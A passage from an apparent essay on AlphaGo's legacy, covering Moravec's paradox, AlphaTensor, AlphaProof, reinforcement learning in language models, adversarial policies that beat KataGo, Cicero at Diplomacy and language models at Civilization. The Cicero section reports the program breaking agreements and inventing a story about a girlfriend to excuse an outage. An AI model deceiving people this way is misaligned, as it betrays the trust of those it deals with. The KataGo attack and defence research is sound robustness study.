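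For machines, though, the mismatch strengthens Mitchell's ranking. Go programs could already beat complete beginners in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. If no machine in 2021 could play charades even as well as a child, then charades was harder for machines than Go at either level. Step 5 should therefore say, more carefully, that machines surpassed every human at one game before they could join in another that nearly every human can play. This version still supports step 6.

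Another complaint is that nobody had really tried to build a machine that plays charades. DeepMind gave AlphaGo a large team and a great deal of hardware, and the team could build on decades of earlier Go programs. No company is known to have put comparable resources into charades. We can learn little about how hard a game is from the failure of a machine that nobody has trained to play it.

The best reply is that researchers had put enormous effort into the abilities that charades requires. Work on language, vision and common sense goes back to the early decades of AI. Mitchell describes large government programmes of the 1980s in Japan and the United States whose systems proved brittle in unfamiliar situations. By 2021 machines were outscoring people on well-known tests of reading and question answering, but in her view they relied partly on shortcuts and were far from having the general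 skills the tests were named after. Still, the computers of the 1980s had little computing power by later standards, and studying the abilities separately is not the same as trying to combine them in one game. The evidence from 2021 shows that charades had proved harder so far, but not that it would have remained harder if it had received equal effort.

That "so far" points to the main weakness of Mitchell's ranking. Someone writing in 1997 could have used Go as the example of a game that children can learn and machines play badly. In mid-2021 Mitchell counted carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and within a few years language models had made it commonplace. Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, notes that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012 and 2013. Most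 of the scientific ideas behind that improvement dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but they needed GPUs to work well. A task can look extremely hard for decades and then become manageable once the hardware is good enough.

Defenders of the argument can reply that it only needs to have been true in 2016, when the question was what people could infer from AlphaGo's victory about everything machines could not yet do. Suppose a later program learns to play charades from huge amounts of text and video. This would refute the claim that charades is always harder than Go for machines. But it would not show that the Go victory had been good evidence that machines would learn charades, unless much of the later program's success came from AlphaGo's methods. Whether Mitchell's ranking still holds in 2026 depends on how well current models play games like charades.

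### Whether Moravec's paradox is real

Narayanan also doubts that there is any paradox to explain. He points out that nobody has tested it by measuring how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for AI, then plotting one against the other. The hard part would be choosing which tasks to include. Thousands of tasks are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing noughts and crosses, and programmers solve them daily without attracting notice. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or deciphering lost scripts, and serious researchers mostly leave them alone. The remaining tasks are either easy for people and hard for machines, which makes them good research problems, or hard for people and easy for machines, which makes them a good basis for useful products. Anyone who considers only these two groups will find that the tasks people find harder are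 easier for machines.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of the four groups. Human and machine difficulty are then completely unrelated, and their correlation is 0. Now suppose researchers notice all the tasks in the two interesting groups but only 10 in each of the others. Among the tasks they notice, the correlation is

$$\frac{10 \times 10 - 100 \times 100}{110 \times 110} \approx -0.82.$$

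An apparently powerful law has appeared, although nothing but attention has changed.

The forum post *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* reaches much the same conclusion from psychology. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and surprising examples come to mind most easily. The post proposes that the difficulties of tasks for humans and for computers are not aligned, rather than opposite.

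Narayanan includes NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a fast exact method, among the tasks that are hard for both people and AI, and he expects them to stay hard for AI forever. Go generalized to boards of any size is provably at least as hard in the same formal sense, yet machines play better than people on the standard board. He notes that researchers work on easier, approximate versions of NP-complete problems, and playing Go well but not perfectly is a similar compromise.

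Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Reasoning may be new, but it builds on abilities that animal brains developed over hundreds of millions of years, so abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could acquire without them. The programs that Moravec admired for their reasoning, such as a 1970s system that planned how to stack blocks, worked only in narrow settings with fully specified rules. Narayanan thinks the important distinction is between closed domains, like chess, and open ones, like law. A chess program can play millions of games and get the result of each immediately, but a program that writes millions of legal arguments cannot get equally quick and accurate feedback on which are good.

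This criticism weakens Moravec's paradox more than it weakens the charades argument. Step 5 needs only one pair of tasks that people and machines find difficult in opposite orders, and Go and charades were such a pair in 2021, even if most pairs of tasks are not. Narayanan's distinction also gives a reason for the ranking that does not depend on evolution: Go is a closed domain, where the rules determine the result of every game, while charades is open, so people have to judge each attempt. Step 6 does not require human and machine difficulty to be opposites either. If the two are unrelated, the fact that people find Go hard still does not indicate which tasks machines will master next.

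## Where AlphaGo's methods worked outside Go, and where Go programs failed

The charades argument leaves open whether AlphaGo's way of learning would work on other tasks. DeepMind has since applied the combination of networks, tree search and practice to two kinds of mathematical problem, with good results. It also credits AlphaGo with a good deal more. Other researchers found that Go programs far stronger than any professional lose to a trick that beginners can see through.

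### Matrix multiplication as a game

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Computers multiply matrices constantly, for instance when running neural networks, so a method with fewer steps can save a lot of computing. The usual way to multiply two 2 by 2 matrices takes 8 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes 7, but needs extra additions. Applying it at two levels multiplies 4 by 4 matrices in $7^2 = 49$ multiplications instead of 64. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program that looks for methods like Strassen's by playing a game.

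Multiplying complex numbers is a smaller example of the trick. The product of $a+bi$ and $c+di$ has the real part $ac-bd$ and the imaginary part $ad+bc$. Computing these directly takes four multiplications, but three are enough, because subtracting $ac$ and $bd$ from $(a+b)(c+d)$ leaves $ad+bc$.

In AlphaTensor's game, the position is a three-dimensional table of numbers, called a tensor, that records which products have to go into which part of the answer. A move is one multiplication. The player chooses how much of each entry of the first matrix to use ($\mathbf{u}$), how much of each entry of the second ($\mathbf{v}$), and where in the answer the product goes ($\mathbf{w}$). The game then subtracts the contribution of that multiplication from the table:

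$$\mathcal{S}_t = \mathcal{S}_{t-1} - \mathbf{u}\otimes\mathbf{v}\otimes\mathbf{w}$$

When every number in the table is zero, the moves together form a correct method that needs one multiplication per move.

For the complex numbers, the table starts with four entries: +1 for $ac$ and −1 for $bd$ in the real part, and +1 each for $ad$ and $bc$ in the imaginary part. Suppose the player first adds $(a+b)(c+d)$ to the imaginary part. This clears $ad$ and $bc$ but leaves −1 there for both $ac$ and $bd$. The second move adds $ac$ to the real part and subtracts it from the imaginary part, which clears both $ac$ entries. The third subtracts $bd$ from both parts, which empties the table. Each move scores −1, so this game scores −3, while the obvious method scores −4.

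AlphaTensor uses AlphaZero's training loop, with tree search and a single network, but it has no opponent, and the network predicts the final score instead of the winner.

DeepMind had to add a lot to AlphaZero. Most of the interesting matrix sizes allow more than $10^{12}$ moves, compared with at most 362 in Go, so the network proposes a sample of moves and the search considers only those. The designers also used their knowledge of the mathematics. Splitting a table into a few products is very hard, but multiplying products out to make a table is easy, so they generated five million tables from random products and trained the network to recover the products. They also rewrote each problem in about 100,000 equivalent forms, since a short solution to any of them can be translated back. Fawzi and colleagues report that such additions improved substantially on a plain AlphaZero. This supports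 what Marcus said in 2018 about the importance of built-in structure.

AlphaTensor's best-known result is a method for multiplying 4 by 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in about fifty years. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. The reduction grows when the method is applied repeatedly to larger matrices. At size 4,096, which is $4^6$, the number of multiplications falls to $(47/49)^6 \approx 0.78$ of what Strassen's method needs, a reduction of 22%. For ordinary numbers AlphaTensor only matched the 49, though it found more than 14,000 different ways to do so. It beat the record at some other sizes, such as multiplying a 4 by 5 matrix by a 5 by 5 one, where it reduced the number of multiplications from 80 to 76.

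AlphaTensor's task, finding ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, is suitable because it resembles Go in several respects. The rules are exact, an empty table proves that the multiplication method is correct, and a computer can play as many games as needed. The task was also an open problem, and nobody knows the smallest number of multiplications even for 3 by 3 matrices. AlphaTensor therefore shows that AlphaGo's methods can produce new mathematical results as well as win games.

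DeepMind also trained a single AlphaTensor network on all matrix sizes up to 5 by 5. It did better than networks trained on one size at a time because what it learned on one size helped with others. Brundage had looked for this kind of transfer in 2016 and seen no breakthrough. AlphaTensor is a modest example of it, since all its tasks are versions of the same problem.

### Proofs that a computer can check

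*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which works in a much wider field. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose software checks every step. A Lean user starts with a statement to prove and applies commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be shown. For AlphaProof, the position is the list of known facts and remaining goals, and a move is a tactic, written as text.

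Like AlphaZero, AlphaProof combines a network with a tree search, but its network estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be instead of who will win. Its tree also has to handle tactics that split a goal into several parts, all of which need a proof. AlphaProof scores such a split by the part that needs the most steps, because the designers wanted to encourage splits into parts of similar difficulty. For example, if one tactic leaves two parts that need 5 and 6 more steps and another leaves two that need 3 and 7, AlphaProof rates the first higher, even though the second gives a shorter proof overall, with 10 steps instead of 11.

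The network, with three billion weights, goes through three stages of training.

1. It learns to predict the next piece of text in about 300 billion tokens, or word fragments, of code and mathematics.
2. It imitates about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.
3. It tries to prove or disprove a huge number of statements and learns from the attempts that Lean accepts.

This order is closer to the original AlphaGo than to AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind had celebrated learning Go "without human knowledge", but for mathematics it again started from human work, and used far more of it than AlphaGo had. A program that began with random tactics would hardly ever complete a proof, so it would have almost nothing to learn from, whereas a game of Go between two random players still ends with a winner and gives the program a result to learn from.

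The third stage also needs a supply of problems. Every game of Go starts from an empty board and the players' moves make the games different, but each theorem is a separate starting point. DeepMind used a version of its language model Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into some 80 million Lean statements. A mistranslation does little harm, because the system can still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

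For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again after it has seen the question. It generates many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general ones, and practises on them for days until it can solve the original. On past International Mathematical Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, AlphaProof solved 33% with two minutes of search on one chip. It solved 58% with 500 days of chip time per problem, including this extra training, which is 360,000 times as much computing.

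DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Another program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, and Google DeepMind (2024) announced that they had reached silver-medal level. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems, which concern counting and arrangement.

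AlphaProof had more help and more time than a human medallist gets. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. Several questions asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. Each of its three solutions then took two to three days, whereas contestants have nine hours for the whole exam. The score shows what the combined system could achieve without a time limit, but it doesn't measure how AlphaProof compares with a student under exam conditions.

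AlphaProof is still the best evidence for the claim about the method. Mathematics is far broader than Go, and a program descended directly from AlphaZero reached a level that almost no adult could match. Lean made this possible by doing for proofs what the rules do for Go, which is to determine exactly which steps are legal and when the task is complete. Hubert and colleagues caution that Olympiad problems use a fixed stock of concepts, while research mathematicians also have to invent new ones. They say that giving a machine a sense of which ideas are interesting or beautiful remains an open question.

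### AlphaFold's debt to AlphaGo

AlphaFold is DeepMind's most famous scientific program. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape a protein folds into from the chain of small molecules that makes up the protein. On the tenth anniversary of the Lee match, Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaFold 2 had solved a fifty-year-old problem in 2020 and that more than three million researchers now use its database of 200 million structures. He and his colleague John Jumper received a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work in 2024.

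AlphaFold owes much less to AlphaGo's design than AlphaTensor and AlphaProof do. It learned mainly from protein structures that biologists had worked out by experiment, and it has no tree search and does not play against itself. AlphaGo and AlphaFold both use deep neural networks, but so do most successful AI systems of the past decade. Hassabis describes AlphaProof, not AlphaFold, as the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. He links AlphaGo to protein folding because its ability to search an enormous number of possibilities convinced him that the technology was ready for science.

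That conviction may have mattered a great deal inside DeepMind, since it influenced what the company worked on next. But AlphaFold's success is evidence that neural networks can learn difficult patterns from good data, and only weak evidence that AlphaGo's combination of search and self-play works outside games.

### Reinforcement learning in language models

Today's language models may be the most widely used descendants of AlphaGo, though its influence on them is harder to trace. A language model first learns to predict text. Many developers then train it further on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or programming tasks with tests. The model writes several solutions, a simple program checks each one, and training makes the words of successful solutions more likely and those of failed ones less likely.

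This is essentially the rule from AlphaGo's second training stage, with a word in place of a move and the text so far in place of the board. A common version compares each attempt's score with the average. If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so each correct solution counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every attempt counts zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The problems therefore have to be neither too easy nor too hard for the current model. In Go, self-play provides the right difficulty automatically, because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, but people have to find suitable problems for a language model.

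Hubert and colleagues credit OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 with showing how effective this training becomes at a large scale. Each doubling of computing power, whether during training or while answering, improved performance by about the same amount. AlphaGo's rating had risen with added hardware in much the same way.

Checking only the final answer is a weaker test than checking the whole proof in Lean. A model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and training will then reinforce that reasoning. Hubert and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem for language models, and wrote that the Mathematical Olympiad remained out of reach for such models. The claim about the Olympiad was out of date when the paper appeared in November 2025. According to Hassabis, an advanced version of Gemini's Deep Think mode had reached gold-medal level at that year's Olympiad, above the score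 AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had achieved a year earlier.

Hassabis says that Deep Think used "an approach inspired by AlphaGo" and that the latest Gemini models use some of the techniques DeepMind pioneered with AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He does not say which ones, so outsiders cannot judge how much the models take from the Go programs. Gemini and AlphaGo both clearly learn by trial from an automatic score, but the basic rule for adjusting a network in this way dates from the early 1990s, long before AlphaGo used it. By contrast, AlphaTensor and AlphaProof reuse AlphaZero's whole training loop, and David Silver, Thomas Hubert, Aja Huang and Julian Schrittwieser, who had all worked on DeepMind's Go programs, helped to build both.

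Language models can discuss subjects as different as contracts and recipes because they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which played no part in AlphaGo. Reinforcement learning then makes them better at tasks where someone can supply a score. Even if every developer had copied that second step from AlphaGo, AlphaGo's methods would account for only part of what these models can do.

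### What Hassabis claimed ten years on

Hassabis calls AlphaGo's victory the beginning of the modern era in AI. He expects AlphaGo's search and planning techniques, combined with Gemini's models of the world and specialised tools such as AlphaFold, to be critical for general intelligence. In a statement that Hassabis includes, Lee Sedol calls the match a preview of the AI era and a "roadmap from the future".

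Hassabis has an obvious interest in this version of events, and some of his examples are stronger than others. AlphaProof fits it well, while AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind program that searches for better computer code, fits it more loosely. He compares AlphaEvolve's search to AlphaGo's search for a good move, and says it had its own "Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices. Both programs look through many possibilities for a good one, but so do many other computer programs. He also includes a system in which several AI agents debate scientific hypotheses, though it bears only a slight resemblance to a Go program.

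He claims less for AlphaGo itself, even on the anniversary. He considers move 37 a glimpse of creativity, but says true invention would mean coming up with a game "as deep and elegant, and as worthy of study as Go". He also describes DeepMind's scientific programs as highly specialised and says fundamental breakthroughs will need general systems that can connect different subjects.

Inventing such a game is a good test because AlphaGo's method has no obvious way to do it. The search that found move 37 could score the move by whether it helped to win. A program that invents games would need a score for depth and elegance, but people discovered how deep Go is by playing it for many centuries. Someone could measure a few things automatically, such as how many levels of skill a game has at which stronger players consistently beat weaker ones. Good counted about thirty such levels in Go. But a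 game could pass that test and still be boring to play. Hubert and colleagues encountered the same problem in mathematics, where Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether the theorem was worth proving.

### A beginner that beats KataGo

After AlphaGo lost the fourth game against Lee, Silver cancelled his plans for the next day so that the team could look for a fault. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) reports that they found none. "The bug was that Lee Sedol came up with an ingenuous move," said Ioannis Antonoglou, one of the team. One loss was not enough to tell whether AlphaGo had a deeper weakness. Six years later, a group led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave searched systematically for such weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

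*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an adversarial policy, a player trained only to beat one particular opponent. The training procedure was a modified form of AlphaZero's.

1. The attacker starts with a random network and plays against a fixed copy of KataGo, not against itself.
2. During its search, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It can run that network on any position but cannot look inside it.
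3. Training uses only the attacker's moves, so the attacker learns to beat KataGo without learning to play like it.
4. It meets early, weak versions of KataGo first, then later ones, and finally versions that search more deeply.

The first attacker won by exploiting something close to a technicality. Under the computer rules KataGo was using, stones left on the board at the end count as alive, even if any player can see that they are doomed. The attacker scattered such stones through KataGo's territory. KataGo passed as if it had won, the attacker passed too, and KataGo lost on the count. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo's network without search. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all of its next thousand games.

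The researchers then trained a second attacker against the corrected program, and this one won by capturing stones. It won every game when KataGo played without search. When KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move, which the researchers estimate makes it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million simulations a move, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

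The attacker itself plays badly. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it. During a month on a public server, it played more than 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. Wins normally give a fair ranking of Go players, but they don't here, because KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and ordinary amateurs beat the attacker.

### What KataGo misjudges

The second attack exploits the way KataGo judges groups that form a ring. A typical game goes as follows.

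1. The attacker places a small group of stones that has no hope of living by ordinary standards, and KataGo surrounds it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring with the attacker's group inside.
3. Over the next hundred moves or more, the attacker slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo mostly plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker fills the last empty points next to the ring and removes all of it at once.

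For most of the game, KataGo rates its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate often falls only one move before the capture, far too late to prevent it. Until move 189 of a game that the paper analyses in detail, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that would be trivial for a person of its strength. The researchers think that even someone with a few months' experience might have found it.

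They also tested whether the ring itself was the problem by comparing two positions that differed in the colour of a few stones, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The score, the number of empty points next to each group and the best next move were the same in both. Many versions of KataGo still gave the two positions completely different evaluations. However the network judges whether a group is safe, it goes wrong when the group connects back to itself.

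David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that the network had learned a local way of judging groups that does not extend to larger groups. Convolutional layers pass information from each point to its neighbours. Along an ordinary chain of stones, this is a reasonable way to count the empty points next to the group. If the chain forms a ring, the information could return to where it started, and the network might count the same empty points more than once. That would explain the overconfidence, though nobody has shown that the network fails this way.

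More search reduces KataGo's mistakes but does not eliminate them. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 simulations, had missed its last chance to save the game. With 500,000 simulations, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the attacker had also trained against versions that searched more, and it set deeper traps for them. Against KataGo with ten million simulations, the capture came about eight moves after the decisive mistake, compared with about six against weaker settings. In five positions from games against a strong setting, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion simulations.

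People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of his games on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. Davis thought Kasparov had beaten Deep Blue the same way in 1996, except that Pelrine needed another program to find the weakness.

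### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu began to repair KataGo by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a ring was already in danger. KataGo soon learned to beat the original attacker, but the attacker won again after the researchers trained it further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences.

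The first defence was Wu's own, which was to train later versions of KataGo on many more such positions. For the second, the researchers repeated the contest nine times. In each round KataGo trained against the latest attacker until it won nearly every game, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. For the third, the researchers tested Wu's explanation by building a new Go program with a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly instead of passing information from neighbour to neighbour. It reached roughly the level of top professionals. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defence.

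| Defence | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
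| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Attackers beat every defence, but the defences did help. The separately trained attacker won 81% of its games when the defender used 512 simulations, but only 4% when it used 4,096. At 4,096, the original attacker had beaten an undefended KataGo 97% of the time. Attacks still took much less computing than building the defender, and the attacker that won 81% used less than 5% as much.

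The attack without a ring depends on the rule against repeating a position. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently planning to take one back. The rule forbids that because it would recreate an earlier position, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network even receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids.

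The transformer's defeat is evidence against convolution as the cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that practises only against itself faces an opponent with the same habits and blind spots. If neither side ever tries to capture a ring, nothing in its games teaches the network that rings can be captured. DeepMind had worried about a related problem in 2016, when it made AlphaGo practise against a pool of its older versions. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a more varied population of players, or letting the program keep learning while it plays, but they tested neither. They also do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would judge rings correctly.

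### A missing concept or an ordinary blind spot

One interpretation is that KataGo never learned what it means for a group to be surrounded. A person learns the rule for capturing stones early on and applies it to a group of any shape. KataGo seems to have learned something that works for nearly all the groups that come up in practice but fails on one rare kind. Tseng and colleagues say that, even after training on many examples, the best Go programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs easily learn. The slight changes that defeated each defence also support this interpretation, because a person who understands one of these ring attacks can defend against the others without further practice.

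A more forgiving interpretation is that every imperfect player has weaknesses and that these attackers had extraordinary help in finding KataGo's. Wang, Gleave and their colleagues accept that KataGo must have weak spots because perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go. Their attacker could predict KataGo's replies and practise against it indefinitely, while KataGo's network stayed the same however often it lost. Nobody has these advantages against a professional, and a person who lost a large ring would be more careful in the next game.

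People have blind spots at Go, as move 37 and AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences showed, but strong and weak players alike had missed these. KataGo's weakness is different because a beginner could stop the strategy that beats it, even though KataGo is far stronger in general. The forgiving interpretation explains why some strategy beats KataGo, but not why one so easy to stop does.

The first interpretation is therefore closer to the truth, but KataGo has learned something about when groups die. It judges ordinary groups better than any person does, and after training on ring positions it beat the original attacker nearly every time. However, its knowledge has gaps that a person's does not.

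This also affects how far the claim about the method can be trusted outside Go. AlphaProof may well have similar gaps and overlook proofs that a student would find. If so, some problems would go unsolved, but no faulty proof would be accepted, because Lean rejects them all. AlphaTensor has the same protection, since a wrong method leaves nonzero numbers in the table. A Go program has no such check during a game and must rely on its own evaluation of the position. A program that used the same method to trade shares or drive a car would also lack this check, and people might learn of a blind spot only after it had cost them money or caused a crash.

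## How machines have done at Diplomacy, Civilization and charades

In 2018 Marcus named three games that require things Go does not: Diplomacy, Civilization and charades. A program has since outscored most human players at Diplomacy, but language models still usually lose at Civilization to the game's own computer players. Researchers have mostly tested the guessing and acting in charades separately, and in the published results machines do much worse than people at both.

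### Cicero and Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power just before the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. They negotiate before each turn, and then everyone's moves take effect at the same time. The powers start roughly equal, so a player needs allies to get ahead. But each player is trying to win alone, and no one has to keep a promise.

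In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, a program that plays the whole game of Diplomacy, including negotiation in ordinary English. Its team included Noam Brown, who had helped build the poker program Libratus, and David Wu, the developer of KataGo. In Cicero, a planner chooses moves for the coming turn, and a language model with 2.7 billion weights writes messages that fit those moves. If Cicero is playing France and plans to send a fleet to Portugal and an army to Piedmont, the language model receives this plan and might then write a message asking England to stay out of the Atlantic. Without the plan, its messages could be fluent but unrelated to France's moves.

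*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) points out that Cicero also needed extensive training on human games. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it could not learn only by playing against itself, because nothing in that practice would lead it to learn English.

In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. An editor at *Science*, which published the work, wrote that AI had "mastered" Diplomacy. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested that claim in 24 new games. Each game had two to four human players, who knew that some of their opponents were programs, and copies of Cicero filled the remaining places.

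A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Cicero had 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 games if every place had been equally likely to win. The supply centres are clearer evidence of its strength. Cicero finished with more of them on average than people did, whichever power it played. The gap was largest for Austria, where Cicero averaged 7.9 and people 1.0.

To measure how well the players negotiated, Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded each player's intended moves before the talking began, then the messages, then the final moves. Suppose England suggests a move $a$ to Germany. England has persuaded Germany if

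$$a \notin A_{\text{intended}} \quad\text{and}\quad a \in A_{\text{final}},$$

where the two sets contain Germany's moves before and after the conversation. If Germany had planned to enter the North Sea but goes to Sweden because England proposed it, that counts as persuasion. If Germany agrees to go to Sweden and then attacks England in Norway, that counts as a broken promise.

| | Cicero to people | People to people |
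|---|---|---|
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages with a promise the sender broke | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages the receiver took for a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% |

People were about twice as persuasive as Cicero, although both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages. Cicero appears to have broken fewer promises, yet players suspected it of lying more often than they suspected people. The figures for broken promises are unreliable because only about half of those the software reported were real. The software was right about persuasion 81% of the time.

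Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which only three of the seven copies could send messages. The most useful kind of communication gained about 0.2 supply centres more than sending random messages from old games, and the true effect may be zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. This shows that Cicero's planning was strong enough to do without much conversation, but it is weaker evidence about games with people, since copies of Cicero rarely persuade one another.

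Other critics accused Cicero of deceiving people too much. *AI Deception* (2023) gives examples from Meta's own games, including an agreement that Cicero didn't plan to keep and a non-aggression pact with Russia that it broke while playing Austria. Cicero also made up a story about a girlfriend to explain its absence during a ten-minute outage. These cases are compatible with the later measurements. Cicero sent some plainly false messages, but it probably deceived people less often than they deceived each other. A broken promise also isn't necessarily a planned deception, because the planner can change its moves after the language model has described them.

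Marcus had included Diplomacy because forming coalitions requires theory of mind. Cicero formed coalitions, but it won mainly through better planning and was less persuasive than the people it beat, so its victories are weaker evidence of theory of mind than people would have expected in 2018.

Cicero's design was also specific to Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* presents software that lets any large language model play the full game, so researchers can now test general-purpose models without first building a special planner.

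### Language models at Civilization

In Civilization, players build cities, research technologies, trade and fight wars over hundreds of turns, and a decision on turn 20 may not matter until turn 200. Much of the map is hidden at first.

*CivRealm* (2024) introduced a test environment based on Freeciv, a free game similar to Civilization, and gave several reasons to try language models on it. They can negotiate in words, and they have time to plan because players take turns. They were also trained on a great deal of text about history, warfare and technology, so they start with some of the background knowledge that a person has. Vox Deorum, a 2025 project, combined a language model with other software to play this kind of game.

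The most recent results come from *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), which connected four language models to the commercial game Civilization VI. The models played 23 full games against the game's built-in opponents and won three. All three wins came in the 19 games on an ordinary map at the lower of two difficulty levels, and the models won each by completing the game's space projects. The models lost all four games on a map that allowed only military victory.

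The models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.5) received text instead of pictures and acted through 76 software tools. In one example turn, the model calls up an overview, which shows it in second place among four civilizations. It lists its units, and the result shows an enemy warrior three tiles from an undefended group of settlers. It orders a horse archer to shoot, and the warrior loses about half its strength. A full game takes thousands of such steps and costs $31 to $229 in fees.

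A person playing Civilization sees the map and the scores on the screen. The models received only the information they requested, and they often failed to request important information. Their instructions advised checking every 20 turns how close each player was to winning, but they checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of the 20 defeats, they didn't check during the last 20 turns, when doing so would have revealed that a rival was close to victory. Missed checks can't fully explain the losses, because the models did check during that period in the other 12 defeats.

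The models also often failed to carry out their own plans. Andrews and colleagues compared 142 intentions the models had recorded in a diary, such as founding a second city, with what happened over the next ten turns. A completed plan scored one point and a partly completed plan half a point. The three models with enough data scored between 48% and 66% of the possible points. Some abandoned plans may have been sensible changes of mind, which this measure cannot distinguish from forgetting.

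Three wins in 23 games is a poor record, especially since the models had more than 200 lines of strategic advice written by people. But the sample is too small to rank the models, and the study includes no results for people playing through the same text tools. Newer models were also available when the results appeared in September 2026. The games do show that a model can have a lot of information about Civilization and describe a reasonable plan, yet still play badly because it fails to keep track of the game.

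### A robot that played charades in 2018

Machines had played a simple form of charades three years before Mitchell wrote that the abilities the game requires were far beyond them. *Introducing the NEMO-Lowlands iconic gesture dataset, collected through a gameful human–robot interaction* (de Wit, Krahmer and Vogt, 2020) describes a small humanoid robot that played with 428 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam and a Dutch music festival. The robot and the visitor took turns miming one of 35 objects, such as a turtle, a bridge or a toothbrush.

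To guess, the robot reduced each mime to the points where the hands changed direction, measured relative to the shoulders. It then looked for the eight most similar recordings of earlier players. If four were of spoons, three of combs and one of a toothbrush, it guessed a spoon. It was right 17.7% of the time at the museum and 21.0% at the festival, compared with about 3% for random guesses.

On its turn to act, the robot copied the movements of an earlier visitor. People chose from four pictures, or from three after a wrong first guess, and were right 41.9% of the time at the museum and 50.3% at the festival. Random choice would have been right between 25% and 33% of the time. The robot was a poor actor partly because it could not move its three fingers separately and had to perform slowly.

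The robot played a real game with people and did better than chance in both roles. It was limited to 35 objects and could not invent a mime. If a visitor guessed wrong, it often played a different recording, but it did not base that choice on what the visitor had misunderstood.

### Guessing what someone is miming

Vision-language models can recognise far more actions than that robot because they have learned from enormous numbers of images and videos. *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (Cho, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they can still recognise actions when the usual objects are missing. Its test, MIME, contains 86 mimed actions, such as playing the violin and swimming.

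They made the videos in four steps.

1. Two actors, one of them a professional, performed a list of actions in suits that record the body's movements.
2. Cho and colleagues kept a recording only if at least two of three viewers could name the action without being told what it was. This left 86 recordings of 47 kinds of action.
3. They used graphics software to transfer the movements to an animated man in ordinary clothes.
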